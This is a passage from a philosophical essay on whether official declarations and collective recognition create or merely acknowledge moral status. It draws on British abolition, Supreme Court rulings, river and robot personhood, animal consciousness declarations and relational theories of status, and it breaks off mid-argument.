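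In Jamaica, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned a strike for the days after Christmas 1831, in which people would refuse to work unless their owners paid them. It grew into a revolt of perhaps 60,000 people. The rebels killed about 14 white people, and the colonial authorities killed more than 500 rebels, many by hanging after brief trials. White mobs destroyed missionaries' chapels, and some of the missionaries sailed to Britain, where they told large audiences and parliamentary committees what had happened. In 1833, Parliament received over 5,000 petitions against slavery, with more than a million signatures, and voted to abolish it.

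The revolt gave politicians two reasons to act. The first was that slavery would be dangerous and expensive to maintain if such revolts continued. An MP who voted for abolition on those grounds would have been making a concession, as in Harman's tacit bargains, and need not have thought any better of the people in Jamaica. The second was that the revolt was evidence against the belief that the slaves were contented, which is very hard to keep believing when thousands of them are risking death to be free. Anderson's account depends on this evidence, because it makes resistance a way of correcting moral beliefs as well as a way of winning concessions.

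Resistance didn't always help the campaign. In the 1790s, defenders of the slave trade cited the killing in Saint-Domingue as proof that talk of abolition led to massacres, which probably helped delay the ban. By 1832, much of the British public had heard arguments against slavery for over forty years, and many people had signed petitions or given up sugar. They were more likely to see the Jamaican rebels as workers whose demands were reasonable. If that is right, the revolt was effective in Britain partly because argument had prepared people to see it this way.

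Some historians doubt that moral campaigning was so important. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its West Indian colonies declined in economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. The Reform Act of 1832 also helped the campaign by removing many of the parliamentary seats that the planters' allies controlled. Without it, the petitioners of 1833 might have failed, as those of 1792 had. It is therefore safer to claim that the campaign was necessary for abolition than that it was sufficient.

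Abolition also fell far short of full recognition. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved. It also required most of the freed people to keep working unpaid for their former owners, as "apprentices", for up to six years, though further protests ended the scheme in 1838. Even the campaign's own emblem, with the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", showed an African man in chains, kneeling as he appealed to British people to recognise him as an equal.

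Campaigners for animals can copy the petitions and boycotts, but pigs can't write autobiographies or organise strikes. When a pig struggles on the way to slaughter, people may see that it is frightened, but few take it to be demanding anything. Film may be a partial substitute, because it shows people how the animals react to what happens to them. In the second Riverside experiment, students who had watched footage from factory farms were no more likely than the others to say that eating the animals was wrong, but they seem to have cut down on meat the most.

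## What official declarations change

In 1833, the British Parliament pronounced slavery "utterly and for ever abolished and declared unlawful" across most of the colonies. Once the Act came into force, nobody in those colonies could legally own another person, because Parliament had said so. But Parliament could not make planters see the people they had enslaved as equals by passing an Act.

An official declaration can still help recognition spread by showing people what others think or by penalising those who carry on as before.

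### Telling everyone at once

The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015), in *Elevating Common Knowledge*, imagines millions of people who each want to join a march, but only if a million others do. If nobody expects the others to turn up, everyone stays at home. Telling each person privately about the march isn't enough, because each also needs to know that the others have heard. The march has to be common knowledge, as Lewis said a convention must be, and a public announcement is the easiest way to make it so.

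The same problem arises in the town where everyone privately believes that pigs matter but expects the neighbours to laugh. Suppose the council writes to each household to say that most residents object to sow crates. A woman who reads the letter learns that most of her neighbours object, but she can't be sure that they read their letters. If the mayor announces it at the summer fair instead, she can see that her neighbours are listening too.

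Chwe cites an experiment by Eric Arias that separated the two kinds of message. In 2013, the community loudspeaker in the Mexican village of San Bartolomé Quialana broadcast a soap opera about a loving husband who turns violent. Hills stop some households from hearing the loudspeaker, and Arias invited a random selection of these households to listen to the same recording at home on CD.

People who listened alone showed no detectable change in their attitudes to violence against women. Those who heard the loudspeaker became less accepting of it, and thought the rest of the village was less accepting too. Both groups heard the same script, which included lines about what the citizens of Quialana believe, but only the public broadcast let listeners know that their neighbours had also heard it. The study covered only one small village, and Arias couldn't randomly assign people to a side of the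 hills, so the two areas may have differed in some way he didn't measure.

Public pledges can work similarly. Chinese parents bound their daughters' feet for centuries partly because a girl with unbound feet would struggle to find a husband. Reformers set up societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Chwe, following the political scientist Gerry Mackie, credits these pledges with helping to end the practice within a generation. Each pledge committed only the family that made it, but other families learned from it that their daughters would be able to marry with unbound feet.

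Farmers and shoppers don't depend on each other's choices in quite the way that families practising footbinding did. A family that gave it up alone might have ruined its daughter's marriage prospects, whereas a shopper can stop buying pork without waiting for anyone else. A declaration about pigs therefore helps mainly where fear of disapproval was holding people back. Where people don't care about pigs, it will only make their indifference common knowledge.

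### What people learn from a law

Laws can have the same effect as the mayor's speech. The legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that they influence behavior by what they express as well as by threatening punishment. In a lecture summarised in University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, he gave the example of a one-way sign. A driver who ignores it risks a head-on collision, so she has good reason to obey even if there are no police and she doesn't respect the government.

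McAdams argued in *Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) that when people want to coordinate, a law draws everyone's attention to one way of doing so. *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* describes the resulting expectations as self-fulfilling, since each person follows the law because she expects the others to.

This applies less well to pigs, because a farmer who uses crates doesn't collide with farmers who don't. But McAdams also thinks that people learn from a law what others believe. A new smoking ban may reveal that more people disapprove of smoking than anyone had realised, and that legislators think it harmful. A non-smoker may then be readier to complain, and a smoker who expects complaints may put out his cigarette before anyone asks. Similarly, shoppers would learn from a ban on sow crates that this part of the pork business was no longer a purely personal choice.

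McAdams accepts that this works only on people who want to avoid a quarrel. Some smokers enjoy one, and to influence them the law needs a penalty or some authority they respect. The same is true of a farmer who doesn't mind what his neighbours think. A fine may still make crates more expensive than open pens. In the earlier village model, the fine would lower the share of people who had to join before the rest gained by joining.

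Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, tested whether laws change what people consider socially acceptable. They asked 7,000 people in Britain, the United States and China about actions that are legal up to some threshold and illegal beyond it, such as driving at different speeds. Two acts just either side of a threshold are almost identical, so if people judge them very differently, the law is probably the reason. Lane and colleagues concluded that laws can change social norms. It is less clear how far this extends to moral status. People know that a speed limit has to be set somewhere, and they may defer to the law on the exact number but not on which beings have moral status.

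The psychologist and legal scholar Janice Nadler (2017) argues that laws work more by changing the values and norms of groups, which then influence individuals, than by changing individuals' attitudes one at a time. If she is right, a law should first change what people think others approve of. The US Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage let psychologists test this.

### The ruling on same-sex marriage

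In June 2015, the US Supreme Court decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples had a right to marry anywhere in the United States. Tankard and Paluck (2017) studied the public's response in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, using an experiment before the ruling and a series of surveys before and after it.

Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017) reports an experiment in which 1,673 people read an invented forecast of a ruling on same-sex marriage. Some read that a panel of experts thought a favourable ruling very likely, and others read that the panel thought it very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling gave higher estimates of public support and expressed more favourable attitudes themselves.

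Tankard and Paluck surveyed another 1,063 people five times between March and late July 2015. Just after the ruling, participants' estimates of Americans' support for same-sex marriage jumped, and so did their expectation that support would keep growing. The shift was still there weeks later, but participants' own attitudes did not change. Data from different people before and after the ruling showed the same pattern, so repeated questioning is unlikely to explain the result.

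Attitudes changed in the experiment but not in the surveys, and the reason is unclear. The experiment compared people who had just read opposite forecasts, a sharper contrast than someone who had followed the case for months would have experienced between June and July. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard says that people's opinions are connected to their other views, such as religious ones, which makes them hard to change. The surveys are the better guide to the effect of an actual ruling within a few weeks, but the experiment is a reason not to conclude that official decisions can never change what people think.

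The size of the jump is also uncertain. Paluck's research group, in Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, put it at twice the growth in personal support over the previous 15 years. This is hard to believe, because Pew Research Center polls show personal support rising by about 20 percentage points over roughly that period, which would imply a jump of about 40 points in a few days.

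The surveys also can't separate the effect of the ruling from that of the celebrations that followed. Crowds marched, couples posted their wedding pictures and the White House was lit in rainbow colours. Someone who didn't know about the ruling might have drawn the same conclusion about public opinion from the parades.

### A ruling that moved expectations the other way

In 2022, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Most of the public disagreed with the ruling.

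For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights*, Clark, Paluck and colleagues surveyed people before a draft of the opinion leaked on 2 May, after the leak, and again after the official ruling in June. They used two samples, one with the same people each time and one with different people. Between the leak and the period after the ruling, participants' estimates of the share of Americans who thought abortion should be legal rose by 2.4 percentage points in the first sample and 2.0 in the second. The researchers think people were responding to coverage of the opposition, including polls that spread widely on Twitter.

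Personal opinions about abortion changed little after the ruling. Support for legal access rose by 2.6 points in the second sample but showed no reliable change in the first. Neither sample showed a reliable change in the share of people who thought abortion morally wrong.

The ruling did change people's beliefs about when a fetus can survive outside the womb, a biological fact that the court had no power to alter. The case concerned a Mississippi law that banned most abortions after 15 weeks. After the ruling, participants' average estimate of when a fetus can survive dropped from above 15 weeks to below it, although no fetus can survive that early. They had apparently taken the law's 15-week limit as a clue to the biology.

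In the sample that followed the same people from before the leak to after the ruling, the court's perceived legitimacy fell by about 11 points among Democrats and rose by nearly 8 among Republicans. Officials' power to make declarations depends on people's acceptance, so a government that declared pigs to be moral patients against the wishes of most voters might find its next declaration harder to make.

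### Causing recognition without creating it

Both rulings were declarations in the full sense, because the judges held the right office and, by ruling, made it a legal fact that same-sex couples could marry in every state, and later that the constitution no longer protected abortion. The changes in people's expectations were a different kind of effect. People inferred from the 2015 decision, or from the parades, that Americans supported same-sex marriage, though the judges had not declared this.

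Tankard and Paluck's experiment shows the difference clearly, because it changed people's expectations without any ruling. An invented forecast can't give anyone the right to marry, but it can change people's idea of what others think. The abortion ruling is even clearer evidence. A successful declaration makes its content true, so if people's expectations were created by declaration, they should have moved in the court's direction.

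A declaration can therefore make people more likely to recognise some kind of being in the same way that a petition or a well-attended funeral can. Even a false report of a declaration might have this effect. This supports the claim that official words help to cause recognition, which Gorr never denied, but not the claim that they make a being matter. A defender of the performative view can still welcome the effect, since it means that official words are very important.

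Another reason for caution in applying the marriage studies to pigs is that hardly anyone in the American debate thought that a gay man's pain didn't count, or that hurting him wronged only his relatives. The dispute was about equal standing among people who already had moral status. Gay people could also argue their own case, and many of the voters who changed their minds had talked about it with a gay friend or cousin.

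Abortion is a closer case, because people disagree about the moral status of the fetus. Clark and colleagues found that the court's 2022 decision was followed by no reliable change in people's own moral opposition to abortion, or in how much moral opposition they attributed to other Americans. The court left the question of the fetus's moral status open, but if an official decision could easily change people's minds about who has moral status, this one might have had some effect.

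### Attitudes over several years

Attitudes may take longer than a few weeks to follow an official declaration. A study by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (McGill University, 2019) used about a million Americans' answers to online tests of bias against gay people, collected over more than a decade. In states that legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias was falling before legalisation and fell roughly twice as fast afterwards. In states that had same-sex marriage only because the federal ruling imposed it, bias increased after the ruling.

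Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, suggests that support in those states had not yet reached the tipping point at which most people would accept the ruling. He also acknowledges that laws and public opinion could each influence the other. States presumably passed these laws when local opinion was changing fast, so some of the later change might have happened without them.

European surveys suggest that laws themselves affect attitudes. Countries recognised same-sex couples in different years, so economists can compare how attitudes changed in countries that had recognised them and in countries that hadn't yet. After recognition, the share of people who agreed that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish rose by 3.6 percentage points more than in countries that hadn't changed their laws, which is about a third of the total increase over the period. The method can't rule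 out that each country changed its law just as opinion was about to shift anyway.

News of a ruling can also produce a backlash in a country where it has no force. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, used a European survey under way in Israel when the US Supreme Court announced its decision on same-sex marriage. Israelis who answered after the news were more hostile to homosexuality than those who answered before it. Turnbull-Dugarte calls this "anticipatory" backlash. Some Israelis may have feared that their own country would be next.

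*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of research on gay, lesbian and bisexual adults, describes four responses that Flores and Barclay think a new marriage law might provoke:

- legitimacy, where support grows because the law has endorsed it;
- backlash, where support falls;
- polarisation, where supporters and opponents move further apart;
- consensus, where attitudes stay the same because the law only caught up with them.

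Most of the evidence in the review suggests that official declarations lend legitimacy to the recognition of moral status, but evidence from the American states suggests when to expect backlash instead. A declaration seems to strengthen recognition where it is already growing and to provoke resistance where the declaration comes from outside. A court ruling therefore seems unlikely to make a reluctant country take the moral status of pigs seriously.

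### Four declarations compared

Four well-known declarations gave some kind of standing to human beings, rivers and a robot. They differed greatly in how much was already in place when they were made.

| Declaration | What existed before | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights, 1948 | The United Nations Charter, the Nuremberg trials and widespread horror at Nazi crimes | Binding treaties, in force from 1976, and decades of campaigns that cited the text |
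| Te Awa Tupua Act, New Zealand, 2017 | More than a century of Māori claims to the Whanganui River | Guardians who act for the river, and a fund for its health |
| Uttarakhand High Court rulings, India, 2017 | Hindu worship of the Ganges and Yamuna, and a legal tradition of treating deities as persons | India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling on the two rivers within four months |
| Saudi citizenship for the robot Sophia, 2017 | Publicity for the robot, but no practice of treating robots as citizens | Ridicule, and no clear change in how anyone treats robots |

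The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is Coeckelbergh's main example, but it is only partly a declaration in the technical sense. The United Nations General Assembly could not make law for its members. Eleanor Roosevelt, who chaired the commission that drafted the text, told the delegates that it was not a treaty and created no legal obligations. The Declaration's first article begins "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights", which reads like an assertion. But the Assembly could create an official standard by voting, and it proclaimed the Declaration as one.

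Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, none voted against it, and eight abstained, including Saudi Arabia, the Soviet Union and South Africa, whose new government had just begun to build apartheid. Britain and France voted in favour while ruling millions of colonial subjects who had little say in their own government. Evidently, most governments already expected that open opposition to human rights would look bad, and the vote made that expectation public. The vote did much less to change how governments acted, and South Africa kept apartheid into the 1990s.

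Campaigners could now quote to a government a text it had voted for, which was an advantage over having only an argument. It is hard to know how much difference this made. Colonial independence movements and the American civil rights movement had begun before 1948, and the war had already discredited racial doctrines. The Universal Declaration might fail the third of the four tests for a declaration-based explanation, because much of what followed could have happened anyway.

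New Zealand's Te Awa Tupua Act, which recognises the Whanganui River as a legal person, received royal assent on 20 March 2017. On the same day, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand ruled that the Ganges and the Yamuna were legal persons. Officials with legal power made both declarations, but only New Zealand's lasted.

Māori of the Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor and had pressed their claims to it since the nineteenth century. The Act settled those claims after long negotiations. It recognises the river as "an indivisible and living whole", makes it a legal person, and provides for two guardians, one nominated by the Māori groups with interests in the river and one by the government. The people who had to make the arrangement work had already agreed to it. In the view of Māori, Parliament was belatedly recognising a relationship that was centuries old.

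The Indian ruling arose from a dispute about land beside a canal. The judges appointed state officials as the rivers' guardians without their agreement, and ten days later extended similar status to glaciers, lakes and forests. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers also flow through other states and asking whether its officials would have to pay damages when a river flooded. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July. Although millions of Hindus revere the Ganges as a goddess, the judges lacked people who were willing and able to do what the new status required.

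Neither case shows that a river became a moral patient. Companies are legal persons too, and nobody thinks that registering a company makes it matter for its own sake. Legal personhood let the Whanganui River hold rights and appear in court through its guardians, and someone could support that for the sake of the people who live along its banks.

Danaher's *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* describes how Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanlike robot made by Hanson Robotics, at an investment conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017. Many people took this for a marketing stunt. Sarah Porter, who founded an AI conference, joked that she would put her smartphone in a dress, call it Isobel and teach it to walk. Bryson called the grant insulting, given how many rights the Saudi government denied to women and migrant workers.

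A government has authority over who counts as its citizen, so the gesture arguably met the condition that the neighbour with the toaster failed to meet. But the rights and duties that ought to come with the status were missing. A citizen can usually hold a passport, own property and object to being locked up, and it is unclear which of these Sophia could do. Without such rights and duties, the title of citizen meant little. If people learn about social norms mainly from how others react, as the abortion surveys suggest, the public mockery may even have confirmed to people that almost nobody thinks robots matter.

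Danaher thinks that robots could have significant moral status. In his view, if a robot consistently behaves like a being that people agree has moral status, that is enough reason to treat it the same way. He keeps legal and moral status separate. He doesn't cite Sophia's Saudi citizenship as evidence, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

### Declarations that scientists sign

Some declarations assess scientific evidence rather than try to create a status. In July 2012, a group of neuroscientists signed the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, which stated that all mammals and birds, and many other animals such as octopuses, have the brain structures that generate consciousness. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, issued in April 2024, stated that there is strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in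 all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including crabs and insects. It added that it is irresponsible to ignore this possibility when making decisions that affect such animals.

Declarations on animal consciousness are assertions, and the number of professors who sign them has no effect on whether crabs feel anything. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness also makes a moral claim, that it is irresponsible to ignore, in decisions affecting an animal, a realistic possibility that the animal is conscious. Its signatories defend this claim by pointing to the evidence, as one would expect of people trying to persuade.

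Publicly signed declarations make experts' views known to their colleagues and to the public, which the evidence alone does not do. A biologist who suspected that fish were conscious might once have kept quiet for fear of seeming sentimental. When hundreds of her colleagues have signed a statement, she knows that they take the idea seriously, and they know that she knows. Members of the public can learn what experts think without reading the research. But a list of names can also make an open question look settled, and people may notice the signatures and miss a phrase like "realistic possibility".

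An expert assertion can lead to a declaration, as it did in Britain. While Parliament's animal welfare bill still covered only vertebrates, the government commissioned a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, to review the evidence. The team concluded that crabs, lobsters and octopuses are probably sentient, and Parliament then included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Under the Act, a committee can report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare, and a minister can add other invertebrates by regulation.

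A British minister can now make a spider count as an "animal" under this Act by formally declaring it one, but the declaration doesn't affect whether the spider feels pain. If scientists later showed that lobsters feel nothing, lobsters would stay within the Act until somebody changed it, but most people would think the reason for including them had gone.

Some American legislators want official declarations that AI is not sentient. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems to be "nonsentient entities" and bar them from legal personhood and from marrying. It lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of 2026. Legislators in Missouri have proposed a similar "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act". In 2024 Utah enacted a law that forbids its public bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. A legislature can withhold personhood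 from a machine, but it can't decide whether the machine feels anything, just as it can't decide when a fetus can survive outside the womb. There is also no established public consensus for legislators to record. In the Sentience Institute's national survey of 2023, about one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. The marriage studies suggest that if such a bill passed, people would soon believe that fewer of their neighbours took AI sentience seriously, unless the loudest reaction was ridicule of the bill.

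## Whether collective recognition creates moral status or acknowledges it

A whole society might be able to decide whether a lobster's pain matters, even though no legislature can decide whether a lobster feels pain. The objections to declarations don't rule this out, because people can create an institution without declaring it. The shipwrecked traders who came to accept salt in exchange for fish turned salt into money without anyone announcing it. A society could perhaps create the moral status of lobsters in the same way, through years of habit, argument and small acts of consideration. Coeckelbergh would then be right that people created this status, and Gorr would be right that they didn't do so by declaration.

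### Moral equality as a conferred status

In *Constructing Moral Equality*, Killmister (2022) defends a similar view about human beings. By moral equality she means that all humans have equal worth and the same basic rights, and that their interests count equally. Philosophers who defend moral equality usually base it on a property such as rationality or autonomy, and Killmister thinks this approach has two problems.

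She calls one of them the problem of exclusion. Any property important enough to explain humans' special standing is one that some humans lack. Newborns and people with severe cognitive impairments, for example, aren't rational in the relevant sense. Everyone has human DNA, but it is hard to see why DNA should matter morally.

The other is the problem of natural inequality. If a woman has a higher status than a mouse because she is more rational, a very rational woman should apparently have a higher status than a less rational one. Rawls suggested that everyone above a threshold has the same status. Killmister replies that nobody has explained why a tiny difference at the threshold should matter enormously when large differences above it don't matter.

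Such thresholds do make sense when people have drawn them. A country has to set its voting age somewhere, even though turning eighteen doesn't make anyone wise, and every eligible voter gets an equal vote, however much they know about politics. Killmister suggests that "human" works like "eligible voter". It names a social category that people have constructed, as well as a biological species, and every member of the species gets the status that goes with the category. Since people choose the boundary, they can include everyone. Killmister thinks they have a strong reason to, because any attempt to draw a moral line within the species would almost certainly end in tragedy.

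Conferring moral status doesn't require a declaration. People who say that all humans are equal mostly think they are stating a fact about human nature, but in Killmister's view they still help to confer the status. She borrows an example from Searle, in which subjects who believe that God chose their king keep him king by accepting his authority, even if they are wrong about God. So Gorr could be right that claims about moral status are assertions, and people could still create the status by making them.

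Killmister builds on Searle and on work about social categories by the philosophers Sally Haslanger and Amie Thomasson. Her view is also close to that of the philosopher Ásta, who analyses social categories as properties that people confer on one another. In one of Ásta's examples, a baseball umpire tries to judge the path of a pitch, and her call makes the pitch a strike. The path is the "base property", which the umpire tries to track, and being a strike is the conferred property. In Killmister's account, the base property is belonging to the species *Homo sapiens* and the conferred property is being a moral equal.

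Killmister's evidence that people have constructed this category includes the 1968 Memphis strike, in which sanitation workers carried signs that read "I am a man". Nobody doubted their species, and she argues that the signs made sense only because being human already carried a claim to equality. She also observes that opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement usually answer that all lives matter, rather than that white lives matter more. These examples are good evidence that American society recognises moral equality, at least in what people will say in public, but much weaker evidence that the recognition creates the equality, since people who thought everyone had always been equal would use the same slogans.

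Killmister leaves open whether properties such as sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, give a being some moral status without anyone conferring it. Conferred status then "levels up" all humans, adding to whatever status they already have. Someone could therefore believe that a baby matters because it can suffer, and also that people made the baby the equal of every adult by agreeing to treat it as an equal. A pig would keep whatever status its ability to suffer gives it.

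### The relational view

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel go further and argue that relationships give rise to moral status itself. Coeckelbergh proposed a "social-relational" approach in *Robot rights?* (2010). In 2014 he claimed that membership of the moral community has to grow, which seems to conflict with his later account of moral status declarations. The two are compatible if a declaration is only one of many acts through which a relationship grows. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh now present the performative view as one way of expressing the relational approach.

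Gunkel's version draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person face to face makes a demand on us before we know anything about them. Levinas was thinking of humans, but Gunkel and Coeckelbergh extend the idea to animals. A farmer who catches a sow's eye may feel that he owes her something before he asks what sows can feel. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh add that industrial farming hinders such encounters by defining animals as raw materials.

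Critics such as Henrik Sætra object that the relational approach amounts to the properties approach, because how people relate to a being depends on what it is like. The farmer responds to the sow partly because she looks back at him, and he wouldn't respond that way to a sack of grain. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship, since nobody has access to what a being is in itself.

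The farmer can't observe the sow's pain directly, but he can't observe his wife's headache directly either, and her headache doesn't depend on how she appears to him. If he isn't sure whether the sow suffers, he has a reason to be careful and to find out more, but his uncertainty doesn't show that the sow's status comes from him.

Relationships also seem to give reasons to too few people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a special relationship gives reasons only to those in it, whereas moral status gives reasons to everyone. If the sow matters because of her relationship with the farmer, it is unclear why a lorry driver who has never met her should care how she travels. Appealing to the whole society's relationship with pigs would give a reason to the driver, but not to a visitor from abroad.

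The encyclopedia raises a further difficulty for Margaret Gilbert's view that the authority to demand respect for one's rights must come from an actual joint commitment. If only participants in the commitment get the rights, babies have none. If participants can also commit themselves to giving rights to others, the view places no limit on who or what could receive them. A theory that all moral status is conferred would face the same choice.

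### What people think they are responding to

Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, tests the relational view against an experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues. Children aged nine to fifteen spent about 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which chatted with them, played a game and asked for a hug. An adult then ordered the robot into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. Köhler expects most people in the child's place would be upset on the robot's behalf.

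In fact, somebody in another room was controlling Robovie. Köhler thinks that people who learn this will conclude that the robot doesn't matter for its own sake, even if their distress lingers. Their relationship with Robovie and the way it behaved are the same as before, but they now know that it has no mind. If he is right, people treat their moral feelings as responses to something that can turn out not to be there.

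Köhler is relying on his own judgment about how people would react. A defender of the relational view could say that requiring a mind is a prejudice, but he replies that the defender would need an independent argument for that. He also allows that people may have a different kind of regard for a magnificent oak, which doesn't depend on thinking it has a mind.

### Property-based views

On what Köhler calls the "orthodox" view, a being can have moral status only if it, or the kind of being it belongs to, can have mental states. Many philosophers hold that sentience is enough for moral status. If they are right and lobsters feel pain, a society that ignores that pain is making a mistake. It would be a mistake even if every member of the society agreed, just as everyone could once be wrong about whether the earth moves.

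The two problems Killmister raises are less serious for the sentience view than for views that appeal to rationality. People with severe cognitive impairments can suffer, so they aren't excluded. Degrees of ability matter less too, because a sentience theorist can hold that equal amounts of suffering count equally, whoever is suffering. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sentience can't explain why a dying baby would have a higher status than a dog with similar mental abilities, as most people believe it does. Someone who shares that belief might use sentience to explain why the baby matters at all and Killmister's account to explain why it is the equal of other humans.

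Philosophers who agree that moral status rests on properties may still disagree about which ones. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's idea that a person counts as a full and equal member of society because she has two "moral powers": the ability to understand and act on principles of justice, and the ability to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, though they don't think any current system qualifies. They don't deny that sentience may matter too, but they note that pigs have benefited little from the nearly universal belief that they are sentient. This fits the surveys in which most Americans accept that farmed animals feel pain. Even if a property gives a being moral status, people may not act on it.

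Property theorists also need to explain why a fact about a lobster's nervous system should give anyone a reason to act. Utilitarians say that morality is about protecting interests, and that a being that can't feel anything has no interests. A sceptic may find that unsatisfying, but conferral theorists likewise have to explain why most people's acceptance of a status should give a reason to someone who doesn't accept it.

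### Could a slave society have been mistaken?

The philosopher Vincent Müller objected in 2021 that the relational view is a form of relativism on which anything goes. Köhler gives the most troubling case, in which slave owners harden themselves to the suffering of the people they enslave. If people's actual responses settle who has moral status, these owners deprive the people they enslave of moral status, at least in relation to the owners.

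Coeckelbergh replies that moral status is never up to individuals. Once a community has made someone's status a social fact, a single member can't abolish it by changing his mind. This reply handles the case of a planter who becomes callous in a society that condemns slavery. But it makes the problem worse where the whole community accepts slavery, because the same stability then protects the planter. The abolitionist's claims now make little sense to her neighbours, and so have little effect.

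In their 2025 chapter, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh prefer to call their position a kind of pluralism. They quote Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them, and Charles Ess, who describes shared norms that different cultures interpret differently. Ess's description is plausible for a norm such as respect for the dead, which some people show by burying a body and others by burning it. On this account, though, a slaveholding society was mistaken only if slavery violates a norm that cultures share. If such a norm binds even a society that rejects it, the status of enslaved people didn't depend on that society's acceptance.

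Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also say that their approach replaces domination with mutual recognition. That gives them a good reason to condemn slavery, since a planter assigns people a status without letting them respond. But this reason holds only if mutual recognition is better than domination even in a society whose powerful members all prefer domination. Barrow argues in *Thinking unwise* that the view collapses into relativism and therefore can't give people enough guidance about how to act.

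It is also unclear whose recognition counts. In Jamaica, enslaved people far outnumbered everyone else, and they presumably thought that they and their children mattered. If moral status depends on what most inhabitants think, enslaved Jamaicans had it. Excluding their attitudes would give the planters' answer, that they had none, but only by assuming from the start that enslaved people didn't count. Including everyone's attitudes doesn't solve the problem either, because enslaved people were a minority in the American South as a whole, and it would be absurd if their moral status had depended on their share of the population.

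A conferral theorist has several ways to say that something had gone wrong:

- **Judge from outside.** She can condemn the slave society by the standards of her own, as Harman does. She is then free to oppose slavery, but she has to accept that the planters could condemn her society in the same way, and that neither side has made a mistake about who matters.
- **Appeal to false beliefs.** Many defenders of slavery claimed that Africans felt less pain or couldn't govern themselves. In Ásta's terms, they were wrong about the base property, like an umpire who misjudges a pitch. But an umpire's wrong call can stand, and a planter who knew exactly how much pain he caused and didn't care would have made no such error.
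- **Count only responses under good conditions.** Köhler compares this to a theory of colour on which a tomato is red because it looks red to normal observers in normal light. A colour-blind man who sees it differently is mistaken. Likewise, a hardened slave owner could be mistaken because he hasn't engaged honestly with the people he enslaves.
- **Require the practice to be justified.** Killmister holds that the rules of a practice create real duties only if the practice itself is justifiable, which rules out slavery and white supremacy.

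The appeal to good conditions gives the relational view most of what it needs, but Köhler argues that it also creates a problem. To deal with Robovie, a defender has to count only the responses of people who aren't mistaken about whether something has a mind, which brings back the questions about minds that the relational view was meant to avoid. The case of the slave owner raises a similar problem. The natural explanation of why hardening oneself makes someone a worse judge is that it hides other people's suffering, and it is hard to see why that matters unless their suffering mattered already.

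Killmister's requirement of justification has a similar difficulty. She thinks the practice of treating all humans as equals is justified because living in a community of equals is good in itself, or because the practice protects people from oppression. If slavery is unjustifiable because of what it does to enslaved people, their interests must count before any practice confers a status on them. Killmister can accept this because she allows that moral status can also come from natural properties, but someone who thinks all moral status is conferred can't accept it.

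The difference affects how one interprets the abolitionists' emblem of the kneeling man. The Memphis strikers of 1968 could appeal to an equality that their society already professed, but British society in the 1780s professed no such equality for the people it enslaved. If all moral status is conferred, the kneeling man was asking the British for a status he didn't yet have, though most people would say the British already owed it to him.

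### Human rights that nobody recognises

Searle's account of human rights raises the same problem. He treats these rights as status functions, which people have because others collectively accept that being human is enough. Hindriks objects in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* that people have human rights even when nobody recognises those rights, and that Searle can't adequately explain this. The objection is serious because people appeal to their human rights mainly when somebody is refusing to respect them.

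A defender of Searle could reply that recognition needn't come from the government in question. If a dictator imprisons a journalist for an article, much of the rest of the world accepts that she has a right to free speech, and her government may even have voted for a declaration that says so. This doesn't help people who lived before anyone accepted such rights. The defender might then say that the modern acceptance of human rights covers all human beings, including dead ones. Governments do sometimes change the status of the dead, for instance by pardoning someone executed long ago. But a pardon changes the person's legal record, and if the execution was wrong, it was already wrong when it happened.

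Searle justifies human rights partly by what human beings are like. Human beings were presumably much the same in 1700, so whatever justifies a right against slavery today was already a reason not to enslave anyone then. Moral status consists in reasons of this kind, if they are reasons to treat people well for their own sake. Collective acceptance can add a great deal, including a public standard that people can appeal to and courts that may enforce it. Searle can reasonably say that people create the *institution* of human rights, as long as he doesn't conclude that nobody was wronged before it existed.

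### How recognition arose and what it is recognition of

One might hope to settle the matter by finding out how recognition came about. If it arose by convention, for example, it may seem to follow that moral status is conventional. But each explanation of recognition fits both views of moral status:

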